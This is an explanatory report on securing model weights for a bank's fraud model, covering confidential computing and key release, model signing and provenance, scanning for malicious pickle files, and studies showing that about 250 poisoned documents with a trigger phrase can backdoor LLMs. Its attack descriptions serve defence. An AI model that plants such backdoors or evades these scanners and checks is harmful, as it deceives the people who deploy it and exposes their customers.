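| Intel TDX | The guest's initial contents and later boot measurements | Intel's Quoting Enclave, using a key that traces to Intel |
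| NVIDIA confidential mode | GPU firmware, driver version and security state | The GPU, using a key that traces to NVIDIA |

Protecting the GPU is of little use if the guest is unprotected. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) notes that a program on the CPU starts the GPU's work and handles the readable text and the weights. A host that could read this program's memory wouldn't need to attack the GPU. Intel therefore recommends checking the evidence from the CPU and GPU together. The host can observe the connection between the guest and the GPU, so the two agree on a shared key and encrypt the data they exchange. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains that hardware firewalls inside the GPU block the host from a protected region of memory. For models that need more than one GPU, NVIDIA supports up to eight in its HGX B200 and B300 systems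 and encrypts the links between them.

IBM Z doesn't yet seem to have equivalent protection for its Spyre cards. A guest would normally use such a card through direct access to PCI devices, which the 2024 guide lists among the features that a protected guest lacks. IBM's list of changes for 2025 doesn't mention removing this restriction. Secure Execution is therefore better suited to a small fraud model that runs on the mainframe's ordinary processors than to a large language model. For accelerators without their own protection, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback: attach the card to the protected guest and restrict who else can reach it. But they warn that this approach isn't airtight, and the data cross to the card unencrypted.

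### How the key reaches the right guest

For key release, the owner encrypts the weights soon after training and gives the decryption key to a key service, along with a policy that lists the acceptable hardware and software. The encrypted file can then pass through a cloud bucket, a delivery pipeline and an administrator's workstation without exposing the weights. When the server's operator launches the guest, the following exchange takes place. The description combines NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* with Pattern Labs and Anthropic's more detailed account of the last steps.

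1. The guest creates a one-time pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
2. The verifier sends the guest a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
3. The guest collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU. The evidence covers the nonce, the guest's measurements and its one-time public key.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the owner's policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, revoked certificates, and hardware with its security features turned off.
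5. The key service confirms who is asking and what the verifier found. It encrypts the model's key with the guest's public key and sends it.
6. The guest recovers the model's key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to accept requests.

The host carries all these messages, so it could try to interfere. If it recorded valid evidence and sent it again later, the nonce would be wrong. If it replaced the guest's public key with its own, the key wouldn't match the signed evidence. It could copy the encrypted reply but wouldn't have the private key to decrypt it.

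IBM's usual method makes most of these decisions in advance. The owner seals an image for a particular mainframe, and that machine can then start it without contacting anyone, so the guest can restart during a network failure. But this makes it harder for the owner to revoke permission later. An operator who has kept an old boot image and disk could start a model that the bank has withdrawn, whereas a key service can refuse to release the key for that model.

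An owner can also combine the two methods on IBM Z. The 2024 guide describes sending the passphrase for an encrypted disk only after the guest has passed attestation. On the z17, several customers can also share one readable image, according to IBM's *Generic SEL guests*. The image's integrity is still protected, and each customer adds their own secrets when it starts. IBM's *Retrievable secrets* says these can include a disk passphrase, so a supplier could distribute one image for serving models and each bank could unlock its own models with its own passphrase.

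Sharing an image creates a new risk, because an attacker could start another copy and give it a stolen secret, or give the bank's copy a secret the attacker knows. IBM's tools can tie a secret to one running guest, using an attestation identifier that changes at every restart. They can also require proof that the secret came from the guest's owner. The guest still has to check that its list of secrets is complete and that nobody has added to it.

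### Who controls the key service

The security of key release depends heavily on who can change the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own service, which may already support attestation checks. But a thief who took over the owner's cloud administrator account could edit the policy to grant themselves access and decrypt the weights without attacking the protected guest. The owner could instead run the service on a separate machine, but would then have to secure the connection, build the service safely and check the attestation evidence correctly. The third option is to run the key service inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. This is harder to build, partly because some protected guests have no secure permanent storage.

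For a bank, the main lesson is that the mainframe's administrators shouldn't also run the key service. If they do, they can approve a modified guest that copies out the weights, and the hardware will protect that guest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service disconnected until someone needs to load the model.

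Container platforms add another kind of administrator. Schambach and colleagues point out that someone with full rights over Kubernetes, the most common system for managing containers, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. The hardware doesn't prevent this because the request arrives through software that the guest accepts. Their solution releases the key only to the program that runs the model, after checking that program separately, and disables memory dumps inside the guest. NVIDIA's reference design closes similar routes. Its *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies a guest without remote login or an administrator's command line, and requires the owner to register the image's digest before the service releases any production key. For containers, its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* adds the workload and its runtime policy to the evidence.

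### NVIDIA's division of trust

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party in the reference design must do honestly and what it should never be able to access.

| Party | What the others trust it to do | What it should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Define the approved software and protect the model | The company's infrastructure, stored data or operating logs |
| Company that owns the data | Decide which data go in and what the service may log | Readable weights or model keys |
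| Platform operator | Keep the service available and launch it correctly | Readable weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Implement the protection correctly and fix flaws | Production model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Application developer | Control users' access and handle their requests properly | Readable weights or model keys |
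| Key-release authority | Apply the policy correctly and keep audit records | Administration of the host or guest, by default |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. A bank that runs a supplier's model on its own server is both the data owner and the platform operator, and neither role gives it access to the weights. But NVIDIA's key-release flow uses a key service on the customer's premises, and if the bank's staff controlled that service's policy, the supplier would again have to trust the bank. The design works with different products, and NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes one version in which software from Fortanix, a security company, checks the evidence and manages the keys.

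NVIDIA expects the design to stop administrators of the host, network, storage or data centre from seeing the weights by normal means. It doesn't expect the design to stop an operator from turning off the machine, and it excludes physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing. Flaws in the serving software remain dangerous because an attacker who exploits one is already inside the guest. An application that writes customers' requests to a log is also still a danger.

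The most serious exclusion for a bank is a malicious guest image from the model provider. The bank can't look inside the running guest, so the hardware would protect software that secretly collected card transactions just as it protects the model. NVIDIA's comparison of deployment methods credits confidential computing with protecting both the provider's model and the customer's data. It protects the data only if the guest image isn't malicious or the bank can stop it from sending anything out. The bank can restrict network connections to approved destinations, which makes theft harder, but a malicious guest could still hide some information in its ordinary replies.

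Sources disagree about how much the bank needs to know about the guest's software. NVIDIA considers agreement on signed files, measurements, network paths and logging rules sufficient in many cases, with source-code review as an extra for high-assurance uses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the source code of the program that decrypts the weights and the data, and they want proof that the running program matches that code. If the supplier alone builds the program, the bank can't know whether the supplier added something. One solution is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that it gets an identical file.

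The stricter position seems right for a bank, because a measurement only identifies the software. Unless the bank or an independent reviewer has examined that software, a matching measurement shows only that the supplier's chosen program is running, not what the program does. Auditing also needn't expose the model's weights, which are the supplier's main secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a general program that loads many different models, so reviewers can read its code without seeing the weights.

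Confidential computing also can't stop someone from copying a model's behaviour through its answers. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) describes attackers who send a model many queries and train an imitation on the replies. A supplier worried about this needs to limit how customers use the model as well as protect the model file.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

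The owner's conditions for releasing a key need to be in a format that different servers and key services can read. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released a proposed open standard for this, called the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the release includes a preview of the specification, a software kit and a public suite of 91 test cases. OPAQUE intends the standard for companies that tune models on their own data and for AI developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure.

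To get the model's key, a protected guest first asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The guest's processor and, if the owner requires it, its GPU then produce evidence that ties together the challenge, the running software and a key for encrypting the reply. The broker checks the evidence's certificates, signatures and freshness, then encrypts the model's key so that only that guest can decrypt it. The owner can withdraw access if conditions change. This can stop later key releases, but a guest that already has the key in memory must be shut down or made to discard it.

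OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also reports that two independent builds of its software kit matched across 5,948 files. The match is useful evidence that the published kit corresponds to its source code, but it doesn't show that the design is secure.

The public demonstration tests much less than OPAQUE's own trials. The key broker and the protected guest both run inside one ordinary Python program, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 test cases cover four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10 cases, respectively). All use artificial certificates, and none checks a GPU's signature. A developer who passes all 91 has good reason to think the protocol's logic works as written. To learn whether a particular server protects a model, the developer has to run a separate test on that server. Even then, the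 broker can't distinguish genuine evidence from evidence that an attacker signed with a key stolen from the hardware.

The standard's practical value for a mainframe is also unclear. OPAQUE's reported tests cover AMD, Intel and NVIDIA hardware but not IBM Z. A broker for IBM machines would have to handle Secure Execution's keyed hashes, which work differently from the other vendors' signed reports.

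### How far AI developers have taken the idea

Developers of the largest models have a strong reason to want this protection because their weights are expensive to produce and may be dangerous if stolen. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report from RAND, a US research organisation, that defines five levels of security for model weights. The top two are meant to resist thieves ranging from leading hacking groups to the most capable states. At these levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing with protection against physical attack, keys that never leave the protected environment, and audited code. A bank's fraud model probably doesn't need this much security, but a supplier might demand it before placing a frontier model on the bank's premises.

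OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a similar aim. GPUs would prove that they are genuine, and the weights would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, so a break-in at the host or the storage system wouldn't immediately expose the weights. OpenAI presents this as the promise of an emerging technology, not a description of its existing servers. Red Hat's work with the Tinfoil project, also experimental, packages the weights as an encrypted container image that companies could distribute with the tools they already use for other software. The supplier checks the server before releasing the key, and the user checks the software before sending any data.

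Anthropic's design shows how hard it can be to shut the host out completely. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which accompanied the 2025 paper, describes a small trusted program that decrypts data and passes it to the accelerator. Most of the serving software stays outside this program, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. A key server releases the keys only if the trusted program proves that it started correctly. But not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing, and methods for sharing encrypted memory with them were not yet well established, so Anthropic still relied on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre.

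The small program must also control which code the accelerator can run. In Anthropic's design, it accepts only code signed by the company's secure build server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it. Attestation can confirm that the small program is the approved one, but Anthropic relies on the signature and reviews for the code that handles the weights.

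## The case for signed records of where a model came from

A trustworthy host or a sealed virtual machine protects whatever model someone loads into it, even one that an intruder swapped in earlier. Some engineers therefore want to base trust on the model itself instead of the machine that runs it. Anyone who receives a model should be able to check who made it, what they made it from, and whether anyone has changed it since.

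If the training team signs the model and the mainframe checks the signature, the bank doesn't have to secure every machine the file passes through in between. Someone with access to one of those machines could still copy the file but couldn't alter it unnoticed. An auditor could repeat the check years later without access to any of them. The check needs no special processor, so a bank can use it for models under z/OS or in z/VM guests, which Secure Execution doesn't protect.

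### Models as a supply chain

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue for signing models in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They compare training code to source code, training data to the outside libraries a program depends on, and training to the build, the step that turns source code into a finished program. Attackers have targeted every part of this chain in ordinary software.

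People have started to tamper with AI models and impersonate their publishers. ByteDance reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a training run. Researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the model hub Hugging Face, which a thief could have used to upload models under other people's names. Other researchers found more than a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, and some attackers imitated the names of well-known organisations. Publishers describe their models in documents called model cards, but readers can't verify the descriptions.

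Meiklejohn and colleagues doubt that technology can prevent such attacks, because leaked passwords and impersonation are old, unsolved problems. They aim to detect the attacks instead, and take Certificate Transparency as their example. This system followed a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued security certificates for websites. Issuers now record certificates in public logs, so a website's owner can spot any they didn't request. Similarly, a model's publisher would sign each version, record the signature in a public log, and watch the log for signatures it didn't make.

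According to the paper, model hubs can add signing without any change to the training software, and signing takes little computing time. These points are its answer to critics who could say that other problems are more urgent, that the tools are immature, or that signing costs too much. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing a 14-gigabyte model took 1.4 seconds, and a 2.3-terabyte model took 32 minutes. Nearly all of the 32 minutes went on reading and hashing the files.

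Most of these incidents involved public hubs, so they matter most to a bank that downloads its models. The ByteDance case is closer to the fraud model's situation, but a signature on the finished file wouldn't have helped, because the interference happened during training.

### How the signing format works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers all of a model's files, including weights and settings. Suppose the fraud team puts the ONNX file, the mapper and the settings in one folder. Signing it takes five steps:

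1. The signing tool computes a digest of each file. It can split a very large file into pieces, hash the pieces in parallel, and then hash the list of results.
2. The tool writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and digest.
3. It puts the manifest into a statement in the in-toto format, a standard for signed records about software.
4. The team signs the statement, and the tool stores the statement and signature together in one envelope.
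5. The tool adds the information a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything in a separate file called model.sig.

The model's own files don't change, so the method works with any model format.

To verify the model, the recipient tells the tool which signer to expect. The tool checks that this signer made the signature, then recomputes each file's digest and checks that it matches the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as soon as possible after training and checking again just before the server loads the model. This leaves an insider less time to change the files unnoticed.

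The signature protects only the files the team included. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes how teams commonly sign the weights but not the templates and settings around them, which an attacker can then alter. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would have stopped the paper's attack. The fraud model's signed folder must therefore include the mapper.

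### Whose key signs the model

OMS works with several kinds of key. The signing tool's developers recommend Sigstore, a set of services that means people don't have to manage signing keys. The signer, who can be a person or an automated training job, first logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that links this identity to a new key. The tool signs the model and records the signature in Sigstore's public log, after which nobody needs the private key again.

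The certificate soon expires, but the log entry shows that the signing took place while it was valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* adds that the log helps a company catch a rogue insider who releases a model in its name. This works only if someone at the company monitors the log.

A company can also use certificates that it issues itself, or a plain pair of keys with no certificate.

| Key option | What the server needs in advance | Main advantage | Main drawback |
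|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | Sigstore's root keys and the expected identity | There is no lasting private key to steal, and the log records each signing | The company depends on outside services, and the public log can reveal who signed and when |
| Company certificates | The company's root certificate | The company controls who can sign and can replace a team's key without changing every server | The company must guard its keys and tell servers about revoked certificates |
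| Plain key pair | The signer's public key | It is the simplest to set up | If someone steals the private key, the company must replace the public key on every server |

Sources disagree about whether Sigstore suits a server with no internet connection. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that verification works entirely offline and adds about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) says that checking a Sigstore signature requires access to Sigstore's public services, and recommends keys or certificates for disconnected systems instead.

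Both are partly right. The signature file includes the certificate and proof of the log entry, so the check itself needs no network connection. But the server also needs Sigstore's root keys, and someone has to bring in updates when those keys change. The signing tool's page on PyPI, the main index of Python software, explains how to load a file of trusted keys by hand.

A bank could also run a private copy of Sigstore inside its own network. Petrov (2026) describes one such setup, which used The Update Framework (TUF) to send the trusted keys to each environment. TUF protects against someone substituting the key files or replaying old ones. The bank would get short-lived certificates without relying on outsiders, but it would have several more services to run.

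For most disconnected mainframes, company certificates are the best choice. A large bank probably issues certificates already, and its root certificate rarely changes. The signing tool also supports PKCS#11, a standard way to use keys held in a hardware security module. The example command for checking certificates specifies a root certificate but no particular signer, so a certificate that the bank issued for another purpose might also pass. The bank could avoid this by issuing model-signing certificates from a separate authority. A plain key pair is reasonable for one team that serves one model on one machine.

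### Four attacks on the signed fraud model

Suppose the fraud team's release pipeline signs the folder through Sigstore, and the mainframe expects that pipeline's identity.

In the first attack, someone with access to the bucket changes one byte of the ONNX file. The file might still pass ONNX validation and give a sensible trial prediction, but its digest no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker edits the manifest too, the signature check fails. Either way, the server rejects the model.

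In the second, someone deletes the mapper. The manifest still lists it, so verification fails. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this by signing one of IBM's Granite models, deleting a configuration file, and showing the resulting signature mismatch error.

Next, the attacker replaces the whole model and signs the replacement from their own account. The signature is genuine and every digest matches, so the server rejects the model only because the signer is not the one it was configured to accept. A server that accepts any valid signature would load the attacker's model. IBM's instructions for checking Granite therefore specify both the signer's email address and the identity provider that must have confirmed it, because a less careful provider might confirm the same address for someone else.

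The fourth attack is a rollback, in which the attacker puts back last year's fraud model, which the bank withdrew because criminals had learned to evade it. The old model still has its original signature. It passes the signature check because the right pipeline signed it and nobody has changed it since. In TensorFlow Serving's default setup, the attacker could copy the old model into the watched directory under a higher version number, and the server would load it as an update.

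Kliukovkin points out that anything the approved identity has ever signed will pass the signature check, including a different model from the same team. He suggests that the server's policy also specify the model's name and, where possible, its version. He still lists ensuring that a model is current as an open problem. A bank can largely solve it by letting the server load only the model whose digest is in the change-approval record. An attacker would then have to alter that record as well as the model.

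With signing, the bank no longer has to trust the bucket or the pipeline to keep the model unchanged. It must instead trust the signer's account, the approval record, and the machine that runs the check. As with any digest check, a dishonest host could fake the result.

### Recording how the model was made

A signature identifies who vouched for the files, but not which data or code went into them. The recipient needs provenance to learn that. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording how software was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record includes the builder's identity, the instructions and parameters, and the digests of everything the build depended on.

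Google proposed in 2023 that developers treat training as a software build and apply the existing SLSA rules to it. For the fraud model, the record would contain digests of the transaction data and the training code, the TensorFlow version, and settings such as the number of passes through the data. This would link the model to its data and code, which IBM's walkthrough does not do.

SLSA's current rules for builds have three levels, which differ mainly in how hard it is to forge the record:

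| Build level | What it requires | What it would mean for the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces a provenance record | The data scientist's own script can write the record, so it helps to find mistakes but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build and signs the record | The training platform vouches for the record, so a data scientist can't quietly edit it later |
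| 3 | The platform also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the build's code | Even malicious training code should be unable to forge the record, although it could still train a bad model |

Google noted that developers can train models that don't need GPUs on ordinary build services that already support SLSA, such as GitHub Actions. IBM's fraud model is probably small enough to train this way, but the bank would have to give the build service access to its card data. Google also acknowledged that SLSA needed more work to describe datasets and pretrained models.

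The record doesn't cover what happens to a file after the build. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that neither SLSA nor Sigstore records which registry delivered a file to its user. This matters little for detecting changes, since the digest is the same whichever registry delivered the file, but it matters more if the bank's rules allow downloads only from an approved registry.

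An AI bill of materials is a related document that lists a model's components, such as its datasets, base model and software libraries. If someone finds a flaw in a version of TensorFlow, a bank with these lists can quickly see which of its models used that version. Two common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that these formats document a model's lineage but don't verify it cryptographically. Someone who knows the list is accurate has to sign it.

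A company may also want to prove facts about its training data without publishing it. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that the trainer publish a commitment, a short value computed from the whole dataset. The trainer can later prove that a particular record was or wasn't in the committed set without revealing any others. Computing a commitment to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. A bank could use such a proof to show a customer that it had left their records out.

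However, the proof covers only the data that the bank committed to, and the bank might have trained the model on other data. The paper suggests closing this gap with a trusted auditor, a cryptographic proof of the training itself, or confidential hardware. Existing proofs of training don't yet scale to large models.

### AIBoMGen's locked-down training platform

A developer who writes their own provenance record can lie in it. AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University and the research centre imec, has the training platform write the record instead. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform as a neutral observer. A developer submits a model, a dataset and training settings through a restricted interface but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a bill of materials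 in the CycloneDX format.

The signed record covers the dataset, any base model, settings such as batch size, and the container image. It also covers the trained model, its performance measurements and the logs, and it summarises known vulnerabilities in the container. Anyone with the platform's public key can verify the record's signature and compare a file's digest with the one in the record.

Creating the record took an average of 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job. This added about 3% to a 13-second training run and less than 0.2% to a run of nearly four minutes. The longer runs repeated the training more times, which didn't give the platform more data to hash. A job with a very large dataset would take longer to record, though hashing would probably still be a small part of the total time.

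The threat evaluation analyses several classes of attack:

| Attack | Main defences | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with inputs | Safe loading of models, checks on the dataset's structure, isolated containers | Poisoned data in a valid format passes |
| Tampering with training | Read-only containers with few privileges, a mandatory record for every job | An attacker escapes the container or finds a flaw in the interface |
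| Tampering with outputs | Digests, signatures, restricted storage | Someone steals the platform's signing key |
| Unauthorised access | Login through Microsoft's Azure service | Someone takes over an account, and the platform doesn't yet raise alerts about suspicious activity |

The evaluation leaves out unknown flaws in the platform. The prototype also signs everything with one key, so anyone who stole it could forge a record for any job. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest using hardware security modules and separate keys for each organisation.

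Other projects, such as Atlas, use confidential hardware to attest to training. AIBoMGen relies on a trusted platform instead, because special hardware adds cost, ties users to particular vendors, and has a history of side-channel flaws. But whoever runs the platform could sign false records. AIBoMGen suggests that a government consumer-protection agency could back the platform. This could help outsiders who don't trust the bank, because they would have to trust its administrators again if the bank ran the platform itself.

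The restrictions also limit what developers can do. AIBoMGen supports only certain TensorFlow tasks, and its operators must approve any new framework or script. The fraud model uses TensorFlow, but it also needs its own program to turn merchant names and amounts into numbers. The team could prepare the data elsewhere, but the record wouldn't cover that step. Vandendriessche and colleagues hope that confidential hardware could later let developers run more of their own code, so signed records and confidential hardware may eventually be used together.

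### The Coalition for Secure AI's staged plan

CoSAI treats each signed record as a claim by an identified party, and recipients decide whose claims to believe. A party could claim that a model has a certain digest, that it came from a certain process and inputs, or that it has some property, such as a test score. If a claim turns out to be false, recipients can stop trusting whoever signed it.

The plan has three levels of maturity. At the first, the company signs the finished model as a single package, which would already stop most of the tampering in the fraud example. At the second, signatures are linked in a chain, so that a tuned or converted model can be traced to the model it came from. Conversion requires this link because the original signature doesn't match the new file. However, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the converter's own signature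 doesn't prove that the conversion was faithful. At the third level, signed records describe the training process and the model's properties in detail, and software automatically applies the company's rules to them. For example, a bank could block any model without a signed validation report.

The stages let a company start before its suppliers are ready, but any detail a supplier leaves out will be missing from the model's full record. A bank at the third level that buys a model from a supplier at the first would know who released it but little about how they trained it. CoSAI recommends accepting partial checks in such cases, though the bank could reasonably insist on fuller checks for a model that approves card payments.

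### Who signs and who checks in 2026

Most models on public hubs still seem to be unsigned, although there appears to be no systematic count for 2026. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used commit signing, an older method in which publishers sign their uploads with their own keys. The page for *modelvet*, a tool that checks downloads from Hugging Face, describes the newer OMS signatures as "essentially unadopted" there. The tool's developer has an interest in highlighting the problem, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier figures.

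Publishers that control their own catalogues have gone further. NVIDIA signs each version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and has done so for new models since March 2025. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which access controls limit who can sign for an organisation and a public log records each signing.

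Hubs may have to require signatures or make them automatic. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with three registries for other software. It found that mandates increase the number of signatures, dedicated tools improve their quality, and people who start signing tend to continue. PyPI, where signing was optional, dropped its older signature system in 2023 because few people used it and many signatures couldn't be verified.

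Few serving tools refuse unsigned models, and the ones that do require extra setup. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks a model before the containers that use it start, and blocks them if the check fails. But the add-on was still in early testing, and it checks only workloads that someone has labelled, so a workload runs unchecked if an administrator forgets the label.

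KServe, a widely used system for serving models on Kubernetes and part of Red Hat's OpenShift AI, had no built-in signature check for models from storage buckets or hubs as of July 2026. Kliukovkin has proposed one. In its strict mode, the server wouldn't start if the signature was wrong or missing, or if the checking program crashed. Blocking models without signatures is essential because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise avoid the check by deleting the signature file. A milder mode would issue a warning and start the server anyway, which helps during a transition but doesn't protect the server.

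Speed shouldn't be an obstacle. Kliukovkin found that computing digests during the download of a 140-gigabyte model added less than 0.1% to the time, while a separate pass afterwards added 53%. He measured only the hashing, so checking the signature would add a little more. The proposed check runs only once, before the server starts, so it wouldn't detect changes that another program with access to the same files could make afterwards. Restarting only the main container wouldn't repeat the check.

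Some companies package models as container images, and Kubernetes tools such as Kyverno can block images that lack an approved signature. This could suit a bank that already signs its other containers, though some ways of attaching the model need custom configuration. If the bank imports models using the methods in IBM's mainframe guides, it would have to add the signature check to its own import process.

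### Origin and behaviour

The main objection to signing is that a signature verifies a model's origin but not its behaviour. If someone poisons the training data, an honest team will unknowingly sign a backdoored model, and every later signature check will pass. Supporters accept this. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that a signature alone gives the user no information about what a model does, and CoSAI calls for rigorous testing as well as signing.

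They reply that knowing a model's origin makes other safeguards work better. A test result is useful only if the bank deploys the model it tested, and a signed report that includes the model's digest can establish this. Records of the data and code also help after an attack. If the bank discovers that someone planted false transactions in a dataset, it can find and withdraw every model trained on that dataset. Google goes further, arguing that inspecting a finished model isn't enough to show whether someone has added bad behaviour, so users need to know how the developer made it.

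This reply is convincing about investigation and accountability but weaker about prevention. The bank can trace a poisoned model only after someone notices the problem, and a model with a well-hidden backdoor might approve fraudulent payments for months before then. A signed test report also can't make up for a poor test. The model would still be dangerous despite an authentic report if the testers never tried the backdoor's trigger.

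## The case for testing the model itself

Suppose an intruder relabels a few hundred fraudulent payments to one merchant as honest just before the bank trains its fraud model. The model learns to approve that merchant's payments. The bank then serves a backdoored model, even though the training record is accurate, every signature matches, and administrators cannot access the protected guest.

Some engineers therefore argue that the bank has to examine the model itself. This also suits a company that had no part in the training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began in 2020. The programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because many organisations get their models from suppliers or public repositories and can't see the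 training data. Inspection can also find flaws that nobody planted. The programme found that models often learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these much like planted triggers.

The bank needs to check both the file and the model's behaviour. A file can contain code that runs when the server opens it, and harmless-looking weights can produce harmful predictions.

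### Code hidden in the file

Pickle is Python's standard way of saving objects, and many PyTorch models are saved with it. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and some of these import a function from a Python library and call it. This has legitimate uses, such as restoring a table of weights to its original shape. But an attacker can write a file that calls a function for running commands instead. The commands run as soon as a program loads the file, with that program's permissions. On an enterprise server, those permissions might include access to live transactions. A confidential virtual machine wouldn't help, because the code would run inside it.

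A weights-only format, such as safetensors, removes this route. It stores arrays of numbers with their names and shapes, but no instructions to call functions. The fraud model's ONNX format stores the calculation as well as the weights, but normally as standard mathematical operations, not Python code. Neither format prevents a backdoor in the weights. Many published models also come with loading scripts or lists of extra libraries to install, and these can be malicious whatever format the weights use.

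As a compromise, PyTorch's default loader still reads pickle files but allows only approved functions. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites an earlier test in which this loader blocked 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face because they used functions outside its list. Some popular model providers tell users to turn this protection off.

Malicious uploads seem to be rare. Pradhan and colleagues cite one search that found 91 among about 760,000 models on Hugging Face (roughly one in 8,400) and another that found 14 among 12,793 (roughly one in 900). The searches used different detectors, and neither count includes malicious files that the detector missed. Hugging Face scans uploads using lists of allowed and forbidden patterns, but *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that such lists are never complete.

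To measure what scanners miss, Pradhan and colleagues made 3,000 malicious files of three kinds and ran five scanning tools on them. This set contained no harmless files. They separately ran the same tools on 3,000 popular models that Hugging Face's scanners had passed as safe.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Compares the file's imports with a list of dangerous functions | 0 | 0 |
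| ModelScan | Uses a similar list | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Analyses the file's instructions and allows only known safe imports | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Refuses functions outside an approved list | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches what it does to the system | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling caught every malicious model but also flagged 94% of the harmless ones, so its warnings would be of little use. ModelTracer did best overall, but it has to run the suspect file, which is safe only on an isolated machine. When the researchers uploaded samples to Hugging Face, four of the site's five scanners missed all three kinds of attack, and the fifth caught two.

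These results are worse than a bank should expect from ordinary malware, because the researchers designed the files to evade scanners. Each attack also required the victim to install or download something besides the model file. The restricted loader blocked all 2,000 files that called functions outside its approved list. Nearly all its failures involved a tampered copy of an approved function. The victim had to install that copy first, which may already have given the attacker access.

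The safest policy is to refuse pickle files. If a model is available only as a pickle, staff can open it on a disposable machine with no network connection, save the weights in a weights-only format, and move only the new file to the server. This deals with most of the danger from hidden code, but hidden behaviour is much harder to remove.

### How few examples can plant a backdoor

According to *CatBack* (2025), an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data or code, or by changing the weights after training. Poisoned data is especially worrying because the attacker doesn't need access to the training platform.

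Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of its training data. This was reassuring for large language models, since even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

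They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights. They trained the largest on 260 billion tokens of text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained three models with each setup, for a total of 72.

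The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect it.

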